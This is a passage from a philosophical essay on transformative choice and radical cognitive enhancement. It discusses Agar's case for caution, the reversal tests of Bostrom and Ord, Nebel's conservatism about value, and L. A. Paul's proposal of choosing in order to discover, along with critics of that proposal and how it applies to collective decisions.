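Agar describes two ways enhancement could end a marriage. If only one partner is enhanced, she may find their shared pastimes too simple, and the marriage may come to resemble a relationship between an adult and a child. If both are enhanced, their new interests may diverge. Davies finds too little support for these predictions. A woman who tires of Bach might move on to music more complex than anyone can now imagine, but she would probably still love music, and so might the partner who used to listen to Bach with her. If only one partner was enhanced, the couple could still enjoy food, travel, sex, sport and conversation together.

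Dementia also creates a large difference in ability between partners, and some relationships keep their value despite it. But Davies acknowledges that the comparison with enhancement may be limited. A partner with dementia needs care and may not notice the difference, while the unenhanced partner of an enhanced person would notice it every day. The difference could also be much larger than any couples have faced.

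Davies concludes that the threat to relationships is a real reason against radical cognitive enhancement, but that other reasons can outweigh it. He adds that the threat arises only when an enhancement is powerful enough to change people deeply, and that such an enhancement may also bring benefits large enough to justify the loss. Agar himself accepts some exceptions. He writes that he would favour having posthuman children if that were the only way to avoid the apocalypse.

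Agar also has a worry that does not depend on any particular relationship. If becoming cleverer is good for someone, becoming cleverer still will be good for her too, and she may never reach a stage like adulthood, when her interests are fairly settled. Davies compares this to an infinitely long beach that gets slightly better the further one walks. People who always walk on never get to enjoy it, but most people could stop somewhere and decide it was good enough. They could do the same with enhancement, although the stopping point would be somewhat arbitrary. Agar prefers to stop at ordinary human adulthood. Davies replies that if people value stability, any stable stage would provide it.

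Davies thinks Agar's case is much weaker against radically longer life. Agar argued that people with very long lives would have so much to lose by dying that they would stay at home. To use invented numbers, suppose a trip to the cinema has a one in ten million chance of being fatal. Someone with 40 years left to live loses about two minutes of life on average by going, while someone with 1,000 years left loses about 53 minutes. If the film is worth half an hour of life to each of them, only the person with 40 years left should go.

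Davies points out that people rarely calculate like this, but he also has a more basic objection. A hunter who spares tigers only because shooting them is illegal still wants to shoot them, while one who has come to see it as cruel no longer does. Like the first hunter, a cautious woman with a thousand years to live keeps her desires, and she still loves the friends she is afraid to visit. Her wish to see them gives her a reason to take the risk, and the wish presumably grows stronger the longer she stays at home. If Agar is right about cognitive enhancement, enhancement would remove that wish. Agar says that his argument about identity gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension.

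### When nobody can foresee the loss

Agar's conclusion depends on a prediction about which things people would stop caring about. The pod people are a clear example because everyone knows in advance that anyone who becomes one will no longer love. A society considering radical enhancement may know that its members would come to care about different things but have no idea which. They might lose interest in their friends, or love them more.

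Part of the argument still holds in that case. A person who gave her savings to a random stranger would expect him to spend them worse, by her standards, than she would. She doesn't need to know what he wants, since most of the things he could want are not what she wants. A random change in her own values carries a similar risk. The size of that risk depends on how well her present motives fit her ideals. A cruel man who wishes he were kind has less to fear from such a change than a woman who is content with her character.

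The reason to refuse enhancement becomes much weaker when the society might not lose what it values now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its present life is worth 100, of which 40 comes from its members' relationships, and that the other effects of enhancement would add 15. If the society is certain to lose those relationships, it should refuse, because by its present values it would lose 40 and gain 15. If it thinks the chance of losing them is only 25%, the expected loss is 10 and it should accept. It should refuse if the chance is above 37.5%, but it has little evidence about whether the true chance is above or below that.

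Making the enhancement more radical does not clearly strengthen Agar's argument. A larger change is more likely to destroy something important, but it also makes it harder to say what the changed people would care about. If nobody can understand posthuman life well enough to see what is good in it, it is unclear how Agar can understand it well enough to predict that posthumans would be bored by their husbands. He needs a change small enough to predict but large enough to be alarming. Cognitive enhancement may be such a change if it makes simple pleasures dull, as growing up does, but he would need evidence that it does.

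Conservatism has a similar limit. A person can cherish a particular statue or friendship, but if she knows only that she might lose something she cherishes, and not which thing, she can't compare it with its replacement.

### The reversal test

People may also defend present values because they are used to them. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) think much of the opposition to human enhancement comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs. In one study they cite, researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with less reliable service, 58.3% chose to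 keep it, and only 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

To find out whether a judgement about enhancement has the same cause, Bostrom and Ord propose the reversal test:

1. Take a proposal to change some quantity, such as average intelligence, that people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask the same people about changing it in the opposite direction.
3. If they think this would be bad too, ask why the present level should be better than the levels on either side of it.
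4. If they have no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

A local optimum is a level that is better than those just above and just below it. If intelligence can take a wide range of values, probably only a few of them are local optima, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the current level were one. People who oppose a small increase in intelligence would seldom welcome a small decrease either, so they need to explain why the current level would be a local optimum.

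Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. Evolution might have found the best level, but it selected for reproduction in an ancient environment rather than for modern well-being. The transition might be too burdensome, but the burden comes only once, while the benefits last. The change might be risky, but it could bring unexpected benefits, as greater intelligence did for humanity's ancestors. A tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry. People might also have no moral reason to turn themselves into different people with better lives. Bostrom and Ord concede that this explanation is harder to dismiss when the enhancement is very large, though they note that nobody thinks it bad for children to grow up.

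Janhonen suggests in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* that a preference for the status quo may itself have some lasting adaptive value. It may well have helped people's ancestors to survive, but Bostrom and Ord's point about evolution applies here too, since a tendency that helped people survive need not help anyone judge which life would be best.

In the running example, the society can apply the test by asking whether it would accept a small permanent loss of intelligence. It would surely refuse. That gives its members some reason to accept a small improvement, but they are being offered a radical one. Suppose average ability is 100 and the enhancement would raise it to 500. Someone can consistently believe that 99 and 500 are both worse than 100 without believing that 100 is the best level, because 120 might be better. This is close to Agar's position, since he accepts some moderate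 enhancements. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, for much the same reason.

### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also describe a stronger test. A chemical that will cause mild brain damage gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Nearly everyone would agree to use it, and intelligence would stay where it was. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear from the water. If people do nothing, their brains will recover, the therapy will keep working, and they will end up more intelligent than before. They could prevent this by adding poison to the water, but that seems absurd.

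People in the story preserve the status quo in two different senses. When the chemical arrives, they intervene to keep intelligence at its present level. When it disappears, they do nothing and let events take their default course. Someone who approves of both decisions has accepted a rise in intelligence above the original level. Bostrom and Ord argue that if this outcome is good, there is a strong case for using the therapy even if no chemical ever appears. They claim only that the consequences are equivalent, so someone who sees a moral difference between causing a change and allowing it could still object to the therapy.

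The story is less decisive when applied to radical enhancement. Suppose the chemical would leave everyone with the mind of a small child, and the society has a therapy powerful enough to cancel this effect. It should use the therapy. When the chemical is about to disappear, people learn that they will soon have minds as far above their present ones as their present ones are above a small child's, and that they may no longer care about their husbands, wives and friends. Adding poison to prevent this would still look drastic, but it no longer seems obviously absurd. Anyone who accepts Agar's prediction has the same reason to add the poison as to refuse the enhancement, so the test does not show that they are being inconsistent.

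Bostrom and Ord suggest repeating the mild version. A series of chemicals arrives, people cancel the effect of each with another therapy, and each chemical eventually disappears. By the end, intelligence is far above its present level, and it is hard to say at which stage anyone should have stopped. But an argument that each step is acceptable does not show that the total change is. Agar says people have reason to prevent dementia whether it comes suddenly or gradually. Davies imagines a couple who are deeply in love and go into politics. Over the years their marriage becomes a matter of convenience, and they come to see their youthful love as naive. No single change was dramatic and neither regrets the result, but if they had foreseen it at the start, they would have had strong reasons to resist.

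### Nebel's defence of the status quo

In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that someone who rejects changes in both directions may be fully rational. He uses "bias" neutrally, to mean a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo. This tendency is not always justified. If a genie could switch Britain to driving on the right without accidents, costs or confusion, the fact that people now drive on the left would not seem to be a reason to refuse.

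Present ways of life may differ from traffic rules because they contain things worth preserving. Nebel adopts Cohen's principle that we have reason to preserve valuable existing things even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Either raising or lowering human intelligence might damage such things, including a culture's way of life and its understanding of itself. Someone who opposes both changes can therefore explain why both seem worse to her without believing that human intelligence happens to be at the best level, since a culture that had developed at another level would have its own things to preserve. Nebel calls this a partial rescue of her view, because the reasons for raising intelligence may still be stronger.

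The same reasoning applies to the chemical in the water. A conservative should admit there is some reason to keep poisoning the water, since recovery would change existing ways of life. When the improvement is mild, this reason is tiny compared with the harm of the poison, which explains why continuing to poison the water seems absurd.

However, the preferences of anyone who favours existing things in this way depend on where they start. With the bonus of 10, an ordinary society would rate its own life at 110 and an equally good enhanced life at 100, so it would refuse to change. An enhanced society would reverse these ratings and refuse to change back. Nebel argues that such preferences can be rational. Even so, they don't support the idea that human life is better than the life that might replace it.

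Nebel also warns against giving conservatism too much weight. Conservatism gives no reason to preserve injustice or harm, and many existing things mix good and bad, like the pyramids and the slavery of ancient Egypt. He believes injustice and harm usually matter more than preservation. So a contented society has more to conserve than a miserable one. Conservatives in either society can also use the principle as an excuse to keep arrangements they merely like.

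### Values that change anyway

People's values change even if they refuse enhancement. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Romans who feared Christianity and American segregationists who opposed civil rights also thought they were resisting a radical threat to their fundamental values. Someone in the eighteenth century who foresaw modern computers might have rejected them for the reasons Agar gives. Children in a society that refuses enhancement will still grow up with new technologies and ideas, and will probably care about some things their great-grandparents would have found strange or appalling.

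To compare the two choices fairly, we should therefore subtract the changes that would happen anyway. Suppose the society expects its descendants to abandon 50% of what it now cares about within a century if they accept enhancement, and 30% if they refuse. By its present values, the loss due to enhancement is the difference, 20 percentage points. If they would abandon just as much through ordinary social change, Agar's argument gives no reason to prefer refusing.

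Agar can reply that ordinary changes are gentler. He thinks adulthood is relatively stable, and that the things adults lose interest in don't become "completely meaningless" to them. This may be true of most changes within a single life. It is less clearly true of a society over several generations, because people who inherit different values never cared about the old ones.

He could also say that segregationists were wrong, and that their descendants were right to abandon segregationist values even if the segregationists would have been appalled. This seems correct, and Nebel would agree that conservatism does not protect an unjust practice. But if some present values are as mistaken as theirs were, the people who hold them may not be able to tell, and a society that refused enhancement forever to protect its values would protect those mistakes too.

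Refusing a new way of life can shape the values by which people later judge that refusal. In an example Nebel discusses, Erin spends years trying to become a great dancer. After many rejections she takes up painting instead, and to avoid regret she trains herself to prefer a painter's life. Changing her preference may be good for her, but this does not show that painting is the better life for her. A society that committed itself to refusing enhancement might likewise learn to love its limits. If its members were content a century later, that would be no better evidence that the society had chosen well than the contentment of Paul's vampires is that they did.

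## L. A. Paul's case for choosing in order to discover

Since later contentment is a poor test of a transformative choice, Paul thinks a person facing one should ask whether she wants to discover who she will become, rather than which life she would enjoy more. Paul calls this discovery revelation. A new parent, for example, discovers what it is like to be a parent and what kind of person she becomes as one.

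### What Paul recommends

Paul's proposal changes how the chooser describes the outcomes, as the philosopher Krister Bykvist, one of its critics, explains in his 2015 review of her book. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire would ordinarily try to evaluate what it is like to be one, which she cannot do beforehand. Paul tells her to evaluate *discovering* what it is like. On Paul's view, the discovery can be valuable whether vampire life turns out to be good or bad, so she can compare it with her present life before she is bitten.

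The proposal also allows a person to refuse. In the *Précis*, Paul writes of choosing "to have – or to avoid" the revelation, and she describes both choices more fully in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019). Someone who accepts the bite gives up her human life to discover a vampire's, while someone who declines keeps her human concerns and rejects the desires she would have acquired. Likewise, a woman can stay childless because she wants to go on being who she is, "at least for the time being", without claiming to know what motherhood is like. Two people with the same evidence could therefore rationally choose differently.

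Paul thinks people should also listen to experts and friends, and consider how their choice would affect others. In an interview with Scott Douglas Jacobsen, she says she has in mind decisions that could go either way morally and legally. A man who thinks a war is unjust should not enlist to discover what fighting is like.

### Putting discovery into the calculation

One of Paul's examples in the *Reply* is a man blind from birth who is considering retinal surgery. He would like to watch films and sunsets with his family, but he would probably lose much of his skill at getting around, and people would treat him differently. Like Mary in her black-and-white room, he cannot put a value on what it would be like to see.

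Suppose, with invented numbers, that he can put a value on discovering what sighted life is like. Allowing for the costs he knows about, he rates it at 10, and he rates continuing with his present life at 6. The operation has an 80% chance of success, and he rates life after a failed operation at 4. Then:

EV(operation) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

He should have the operation, because 8.8 is more than 6. If he were less curious and rated the discovery at 5, the operation's expected value would be 4.8 and he should refuse. The two options are equal when he rates the discovery at 6.5.

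The calculation works because it leaves out how much he would enjoy seeing. He probably still cares about that, but adding an unknown number to the 10 would make the total unknown too. Discovery therefore has to replace lived value in the calculation, and Paul needs a reason for leaving lived value out. This is awkward for her because she claims that unknown lived value can outweigh everything else the man knows. If it can, it can presumably outweigh the known value of discovery too.

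Paul could reply that the man cannot learn the lived value of sight beforehand, so he should choose by what he does know. That seems reasonable if he has no evidence about how much he would like being able to see. But Pettigrew would tell him to use any evidence he has, and it is hard to see why being curious would justify ignoring it.

### Novelty, information and hope

Wanting to discover who one will become is different from wanting something new. In the discussion after Paul's Edge talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), another speaker, Molly Crockett, described a study of how people choose among unfamiliar foods, such as a raspberry and avocado milkshake. Their brains seemed to combine what they already knew about each ingredient. The milkshake is new, but it reveals little, because people can imagine it from its parts. Paul answered that having a child had not seemed like that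 to her. Any unfamiliar life would also satisfy someone who only wanted novelty, while someone who wants revelation may want to discover parenthood but not war.

Revelation also differs from information that helps with later choices. Imagine a traveller who will have ten more breakfasts in Thailand. A pineapple breakfast is worth 5 to her. She has never tasted durian and thinks a durian breakfast is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1. If she eats pineapple every day, her breakfasts are worth 50. If she tries durian on the first day and likes it, she can eat it every day, for a total of 80. If she doesn't like it, she can go back to pineapple, for a total of 46. The average is 63, so she should try durian even if she isn't curious about it.

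If she is flying home after one breakfast, she can't use what she learns. Durian is then worth 4.5 on average, 0.5 less than pineapple, so she should try it only if discovering the taste is worth more than that to her for its own sake. The vampire's bite is like the last breakfast, because once the new vampire knows what her life is like, she can no longer choose whether to live it. Her report might help other people decide, but that is a benefit to them, and she could want the discovery even if everyone else were already a vampire.

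Someone may say she wants to discover a new life when she really expects to enjoy it. One test is whether she would still want it knowing she would be no happier. Paul thinks a parent who chooses for the sake of discovery does not do so because experts have told her she will be happy. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025), an introductory essay, is more favorable to relying on such advice. It distinguishes copying other people's values from choosing by values one will later hold, and defends the second as authentic. Even if that is right, a person who chooses this way relies on a forecast of her future values, which she would not need if she were choosing for the sake of discovery.

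### When the discovery is terrible

Paul accepts that a transformative choice can go badly. In a passage from her book, quoted in Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, she writes that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation", because people discover what it is like to live with the consequences. She adds in the *Précis* that suffering can have value even if nobody would choose it over an easier path. In the interview with Jacobsen, she says that some people who are paralysed after an accident come to value who they have become and would not undo the accident, while others would undo it immediately. She takes no position on which response is correct.

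These examples show that a terrible outcome can include something valuable, but not that the choice was worth making. If the revelation is worth 3 and the suffering is worth −50, the person has gained something but is much worse off overall. Similarly, someone paralyzed in an accident can value who she has become and be grateful for what she learned, without this giving her a reason to seek an accident or stop wearing a seat belt.

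Paul's proposal lets people avoid a revelation they know will be terrible. Hardly anyone wants to discover what torture is like. But a person considering the vampire's bite does not know whether vampire life is terrible, so she has to decide how much risk is worth taking to find out.

A bad enough change might bring little revelation, so a person cannot count on the value of discovery in every outcome. Paul tells Jacobsen that Alzheimer's disease typically leaves people with little capacity to rebuild a coherent self. If a failed cognitive enhancement had the same effect, the person might suffer without being able to understand what had happened to her. The blind man's calculation would then need another outcome, with a low value and no discovery.

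### Knowing what a discovery is worth

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul’s Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, asks how the blind man can rate the discovery at 10 without knowing what he will discover. On Paul's account, a person must know what an experience is like to know its subjective value. Revelation is supposed to have subjective value too, so the blind man should need to know what the revelation is like, but he has not had it yet.

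Bykvist considers two replies Paul could make. The first is that discovering something feels much the same whatever one discovers. Bykvist has tried both Vegemite and parenthood, and he reports that the two discoveries felt quite different. The second is that discoveries have enough in common for the man to judge this one by earlier ones. But then he could also judge the new life by his earlier experiences. A prospective parent could estimate the value of parenthood from her experience of lost sleep, strong attachment and devotion to someone vulnerable, so she would no longer need revelation to make the choice.

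Bykvist thinks the difficulty disappears if the discovery does not have to feel like anything. A traveller curious about durian wants to know how it tastes and doesn't care how knowing feels. She can be aware of this wish before she tastes the fruit, just as a reader can want to know who the murderer is before finishing the novel. Bykvist regards this as a radical break with Paul's framework, because the value would no longer come from what an experience is like. Curiosity would be one of many things people already weigh, and they would not need to redescribe the choice. Paul's reply to Bykvist does not address this problem, but Bykvist's solution fits the question Paul tells people to ask, which is whether they want to discover a new life.

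A wish to discover something can still be a poor guide to whether the discovery will be worth having. A man may be very curious about the army and find after a month that there was little to discover. Military life may also change what he values. He might rate the discovery at 10 as a civilian but at 2 as a soldier, which brings back the problem of two sets of preferences. Paul's proposal uses the civilian's rating because the civilian has to decide. It therefore gives priority to his present preferences about discovery, much as Agar gives priority to present preferences about everything.

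Some people also aren't curious. Bykvist says that he and many others do not care how revelations feel. If a woman gave discovery no value and chose on that basis alone, she would keep any present life worth more than 0. She might still want a child to love, and Paul would presumably let her choose parenthood for that reason. Revelation is then a good reason for choosing a new life, but not a necessary one.

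### People who do not want to be changed

Elizabeth Barnes discusses people who reasonably do not want to be changed. A painter, for example, might be very curious about motherhood but not want to become someone who cares more about a child than about painting. If asked whether she wanted to discover what motherhood is like, she would say yes, but she would still refuse to become a mother.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a similar story by Derek Parfit about a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will destroy his ideals, and he tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. He might be curious about how it feels to be a rich landowner, but satisfying that curiosity would not make up for becoming one.

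Paul defends people like the painter in the *Reply*. She rejects the paternalistic idea that people who don't want children cannot see what is best for them. Even if a woman would be happier as a parent, she can choose not to become one because she prefers to remain who she is. Paul mentions the Savage in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who claims the right to be unhappy, to grow old and to catch typhoid.

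This seems right, but it answers the question of which self the painter wants to be, which is separate from whether she wants to discover another self. In her case the two answers conflict. The first question suits her better, though she needs to know something about her future self to answer it. She does know that parents usually put their children first, just as a human deciding whether to become a vampire knows that vampires drink blood. Refusing for such a reason is close to what Agar recommends. Someone who knew nothing about the person she would become could not object to being that person in particular, but she could still prefer to keep the self she has, much as Cohen would keep a statue because it already exists and is valuable.

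### How much experience matters

Antti Kauppinen doubts that experience matters as much in these choices as Paul supposes. If what a woman wants most is to finish a book or bring up a child well, she may not need to know what either life would be like. 1000-Word Philosophy describes a related view, that some aspects of parenthood are objectively meaningful and that people can understand them before they have children. Kauppinen's doubt is also a problem for Paul's solution, because discovering what a life is like may not matter much if the experience itself matters little.

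Bykvist makes a similar complaint with a story about a man who consults a crystal ball. The man learns exactly how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, how pleasant fatherhood would be, how it would affect his career and how happy the child would be. He still cannot evaluate fatherhood, because he does not know the exact texture of the experience. Bykvist calls such a person a texture fetishist. He thinks such people are rare, and that nobody is rationally required to become one.

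Paul replies that people care about the texture of an experience when a choice requires them to give up something important. Reading a picture book to a toddler has a special quality when the child is one's own. A mother may read to her child instead of finishing an important project, and Paul thinks she can't know how she will respond to that trade until she has felt her attachment to the child.

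Her reply explains why people would want to know what a life is like before choosing it, but it doesn't show that they need to know this to choose rationally. The man with the crystal ball knows far more than any real prospective father. If he decided to have a child because he and the child would both be happy, he would be overlooking a detail that might interest him, but few people would call him irrational.

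Bykvist also thinks it would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed to say, "I had a child because I wanted to know how it felt." *Choosing to be changed*, a paper on the ethics of self-transformation, develops this into the objection that someone who chooses only for the sake of revelation ignores moral reasons and her own practical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Paul could reply that the moral part of the objection applies equally to choosing from self-interest. A woman who had a child only to make herself happy would also be neglecting the child's interests. This is true, but a parent should have better motives than either. The objection has much less force against someone who wants to care for a child and is also curious about who she will become.

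### Committing oneself to an option

Paul's proposal is harder to apply when both options are unfamiliar. A woman choosing between emigrating and having a child would discover something either way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Agnes Callard objects that if revelation is valuable for its own sake, Paul cannot explain why one revelation would be worth more than another. In the *Reply*, Paul says that such a person must choose to discover one kind of life over another, but doesn't say how. Being more curious about one life would help the woman choose, but she may be equally curious about both.

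Ruth Chang has an alternative that does not depend on curiosity. Chang (2015) begins with a joke in which an angel offers the chair of a philosophy department wisdom, truth or ten million dollars. The chair chooses wisdom and is transformed, but when a colleague asks her to say something, she replies that she should have taken the money.

The chair is transformed by what she receives after choosing. Chang is more interested in cases where making the choice is itself what changes a person. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, this happens as follows:

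1. The chooser considers the reasons she already has and finds that they do not settle the matter.
2. By an act of will, she puts herself behind one of the options.
3. This strengthens her reasons for that option enough to make it the rational one.
4. In committing herself, she shows herself to be the kind of person for whom it is rational.

The woman could commit herself to emigrating without estimating how much she would discover abroad. She could also commit herself to her present life, so Chang's account, like Paul's, does not favour change. Chang's account depends on the controversial claim that people can strengthen their reasons by an act of will.

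A further difficulty is that the woman's reasons may fail to settle the matter only because she doesn't know what either life would be like. One might be far better for her than the other, and committing herself doesn't help her find out which. Chang's account may explain how she can make the choice her own, but she could still commit wholeheartedly to a life that turns out to be terrible.

### Low stakes and high stakes

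In the Edge talk, Paul says that someone who has never eaten durian can try it because she values discovery, or just flip a coin, and that this is "just fine in low-stakes cases". When the stakes are high, she says, people care most, or at least should, about meeting what she calls the epistemic gold standard, which means maximising expected utility. Yet in *Becoming a Vampire*, published the same year, she recommends choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become, and the vampire's bite is her own example of a high-stakes choice.

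The two statements are compatible if the traveller and the person in the book use discovery differently. The traveller tries durian without working out whether it is the better choice, and if she hates it she has lost one breakfast. The person in the book decides how much the discovery is worth to her, compares it with the life she would give up, and takes the better option, so she meets the usual standard with a different set of values. Paul's answers in the Edge discussion support this reading. She says that experiences may be valuable for what they reveal and that decision theorists should distinguish between types of utility.

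The calculation does require her to weigh what she could lose. In the earlier example, discovering the taste of durian had to be worth more than 0.5 to justify eating it for breakfast once. The same mild curiosity would not justify permanently changing a life she values. Bykvist accepts Paul's approach for new foods in a safe environment, but finds it much less convincing for parenthood or war, where people have more to lose.

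In the Edge discussion, Paul asks, "Is discovery always good?" and says there is no simple answer. One of her favourite alternatives is to follow principles, which she compares to playing chess against a grandmaster. A weaker player knows that moving her queen will have consequences but cannot work out what they are, so she does best to follow sound principles about how to move. Paul does not list principles for transformative choices. Ullmann-Margalit's advice to take smaller, reversible steps could be one, and it would restrain a curious person who overestimated the value of discovery.

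In the interview with Jacobsen, Paul puts the point differently. She says the ordinary model works well for many small decisions but fails for the most important ones, where people leap and then rebuild themselves. This may describe well how people live, but as advice it would be weaker than the proposal in her book, because someone deciding whether to leap would still need a reason. In the *Reply*, Paul maintains that people can rationally and authentically choose to transform, as long as they accept that they cannot foresee who they will become.

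A person considering radical enhancement could follow Paul's proposal by asking whether she wants to discover enhanced life enough to give up her present one. She would need to answer only that question if the offer were about to expire. But if it stayed open, she could make the same discovery ten years later, so she would also need a reason to want it now.

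## From one person's choice to a whole society's

Paul asks whether a person wants to discover who she will become. That question suits someone who chooses for herself and lives with the result. A society that adopted radical enhancement would also choose for people who had never asked themselves that question, including infants and people not yet born. Parents already make such decisions, and Paul's book contains an example.

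### Parents who choose for a deaf child

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve and gives a deaf person some access to sound. Paul discusses these implants in the third chapter of *Transformative Experience*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the decision is so hard for parents. Children should ideally receive the implant before age three, so someone else has to choose for them.

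A child who grows up hearing will have a very different life from the one she would have had in a Deaf community, and each community offers goods that the other cannot. Whichever life she gets, she will not know what the other would have been like, so she can't easily claim that her parents harmed her. Her parents will probably be glad of their decision either way, because they will love the child they have.

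In an excerpt on Gallaudet University's website, a deaf writer with deaf parents says they would stay deaf if offered hearing: "It is who I am." This is good evidence that a deaf life can go well, but weaker evidence that parents should refuse an implant, because a hearing adult might say the same about hearing. The writer once strongly opposed implants but has gradually changed position, which suggests that someone can love a way of life without wanting to decide for other people's children.

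Paul's proposal gives these parents little help. They will not make the discovery themselves, and a father's curiosity about how his son would turn out is no reason for surgery. The boy is too young to have a view. But declining the implant doesn't leave the decision to him, because by the time he can make it, he will have missed the best years for learning a spoken language. His lack of a say therefore weakens both the case for exploring and the case for caution. His parents have to decide on other grounds, such as how deaf and hearing children fare in families like theirs.

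A society considering enhancement would be in the same position with all its children at once. If the enhancement worked only in early childhood, each year of delay would leave another group of children too old for it.

### Members who do not want to change

Suppose a thousand adults vote on the enhancement. All of them rate their present lives at 6. Six hundred are curious and rate discovering enhanced life at 10, while the other four hundred rate it at 2. The average value of adopting the enhancement for everyone is:

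0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

This is more than 6, so a planner who chose by the average would enhance everybody. Each of the four hundred would then lose 4 for a discovery she did not want.

Paul objected that Pettigrew's weighted sum treats one person's future selves like the members of a committee. That objection doesn't apply to a society, which does consist of different people, but a moral objection does. A person who is partly curious and partly afraid gets both the discovery and the loss, whereas in a society the curious get the discovery and the reluctant bear most of the loss.

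A ban also has dissenters, because with these numbers it would leave each of the six hundred curious members worse off by 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Akhlaghi's view that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience in order to discover who they will become. If he is right, a society needs a strong reason to stop a competent adult who wants to enhance herself.

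Dissent is still a bigger problem for exploration than for caution. A woman enhanced against her will cannot get her old mind back, while one who wanted enhancement and was refused keeps the life she has and may see the law change in her lifetime. Enhancing only volunteers would help both women. But if most of her neighbours volunteered, a dissenter could keep her own mind and still lose the society she knew, unless people who refused had somewhere to live separately.

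### People who never had a "before"

Only one generation would go through the change. Their grandchildren would grow up enhanced and have no earlier life to compare it with, so they would never learn what it is like to *become* enhanced.

This makes the value of discovery small in the long run. Suppose each member of the first generation gains 10 from the discovery, but enhanced life is worth 1 less than ordinary life to everyone who lives it. If every generation is the same size, the accumulated loss cancels the value of the discovery by the tenth generation and keeps growing afterwards. If enhanced life is worth 1 more, the accumulated gain from living it overtakes the value of the discovery just as quickly. Whether the change was worth making then depends almost entirely on the lived value of enhanced life, which nobody knows. Paul's proposal can't solve this problem, because people born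 enhanced will make no discovery.

Agar's case for caution has the same weakness. In his example, an enhanced woman loses interest in a husband she loved, but people born enhanced would choose enhanced husbands in the first place. Cohen's conservatism applies for a little longer, because later generations can also value an old language or institution. But someone who grew up without that language or institution would not be losing something she cherished.

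A society's choice may also affect which descendants come to exist. In Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, a prospective parent chooses between two embryos and implants the one with a genetic defect that causes monthly migraines. The choice seems wrong, but it is hard to say whom it harmed, because the resulting person is glad to exist and would not have existed otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this case to a cochlear implant, which may change a child so much that wishing never to have had it would be like wishing not to exist. Paul and Nilanjan Das explored the connection in *Transformative Choice and the Non-Identity Problem* (2020).

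Whether a society adopted enhancement would affect who had children with whom, and when. Within a few generations, the population would consist of people who would never have been born if the society had chosen differently, so none of them could say that the choice had made them worse off.

The migraine case suggests that ancestors aren't free to do as they like, because choosing a worse life for their descendants can be wrong even if none of the descendants has a complaint. But a society that wanted to give its descendants the better of two lives would have to know which was better.

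### From autocracy to democracy

Societies make large changes without having lived the result. Meena Krishnamurthy, in *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?*, considers citizens who have only lived under an autocracy and are thinking of adopting democracy. Life in a democracy may be unlike anything they have experienced. If Paul's argument about parenthood is sound, they can't know whether they will value it, so they can't rationally choose it. Krishnamurthy offers three replies to this unwelcome conclusion.

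First, the citizens may have tried something similar on a smaller scale, by making decisions democratically in their families, with neighbours or in community groups. If they valued that, they have at least an approximate idea of whether they would value a democratic state, and Krishnamurthy thinks an approximate idea may be enough for a rational decision.

The comparison is rough even for democracy, since a family voting on where to go on holiday has no political parties and no losing side that fears the winners. It is rougher for radical enhancement. The closest small-scale version might be a drug that sharpened memory for an afternoon. People who took it would learn whether they liked remembering things better. They would learn almost nothing from such a brief, slight change about whether a far larger one would make them stop caring about their friends.

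Krishnamurthy also denies that citizens need to know what democracy is like. She cites Thomas Christiano's argument that democracy promotes human rights, which people have a moral obligation to satisfy. If he is right, citizens know in advance that they will value democracy for this reason, whatever living in one is like, and this reason may outweigh anything they would dislike about it.

A society could decide about enhancement on similar grounds, but it would need an equally good reason, and it isn't obvious that anyone has a right to superhuman intelligence. If the enhancement also cured a painful disease, sufferers might have a strong claim to the cure, but their claim to the other effects would be weaker if doctors could provide the cure separately. Democracy is also unusually fair to people who didn't want it, because a citizen who preferred the autocrat can vote and campaign to bring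 him back. People who opposed enhancement would have no such remedy. So justice, which favours the move to democracy, seems to count against enhancing everyone.

The remaining reply is that citizens can look at what happened elsewhere. Krishnamurthy expects Paul to object that some people valued the transition and others did not, and that the citizens can't tell which group they would be in. She answers that if countries that started with similar cultural, social and economic features mostly had good experiences of becoming democracies, the citizens have some grounds for expecting the same.

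Moss's problem about reference classes also arises here, but it seems manageable. Many countries have become democracies, and people who lived under both systems can remember both. Some countries have gone back to autocracy, so some people have also experienced the change in the other direction.

The first society to enhance itself would have no predecessors to learn from. Even Paul's would-be vampire has more to go on, since in the *Précis* she tours Romanian castles and talks to Dracula's minions before she decides. The lack of predecessors weakens the cases for exploration and caution about equally, because nobody can report whether enhancement went well or badly. A tenth society could use Krishnamurthy's reply, but praise from the first nine would raise the same problem for it as the vampires' praise raises for a human.

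### Who makes the discovery

Peter Allen (2017) applies Paul's idea to existing politics in *Transformative experiences in political life*. He argues that transformative experiences in and around politics should change how people think about political certainty. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Allen takes the British vote to leave the European Union as a possible case of what Eric Schliesser calls a collective transformative experience. He observes that people had little idea what leaving would be like until they went through it, and he thinks the country's identity in relation to the rest of the world changed in ways nobody could clearly foresee.

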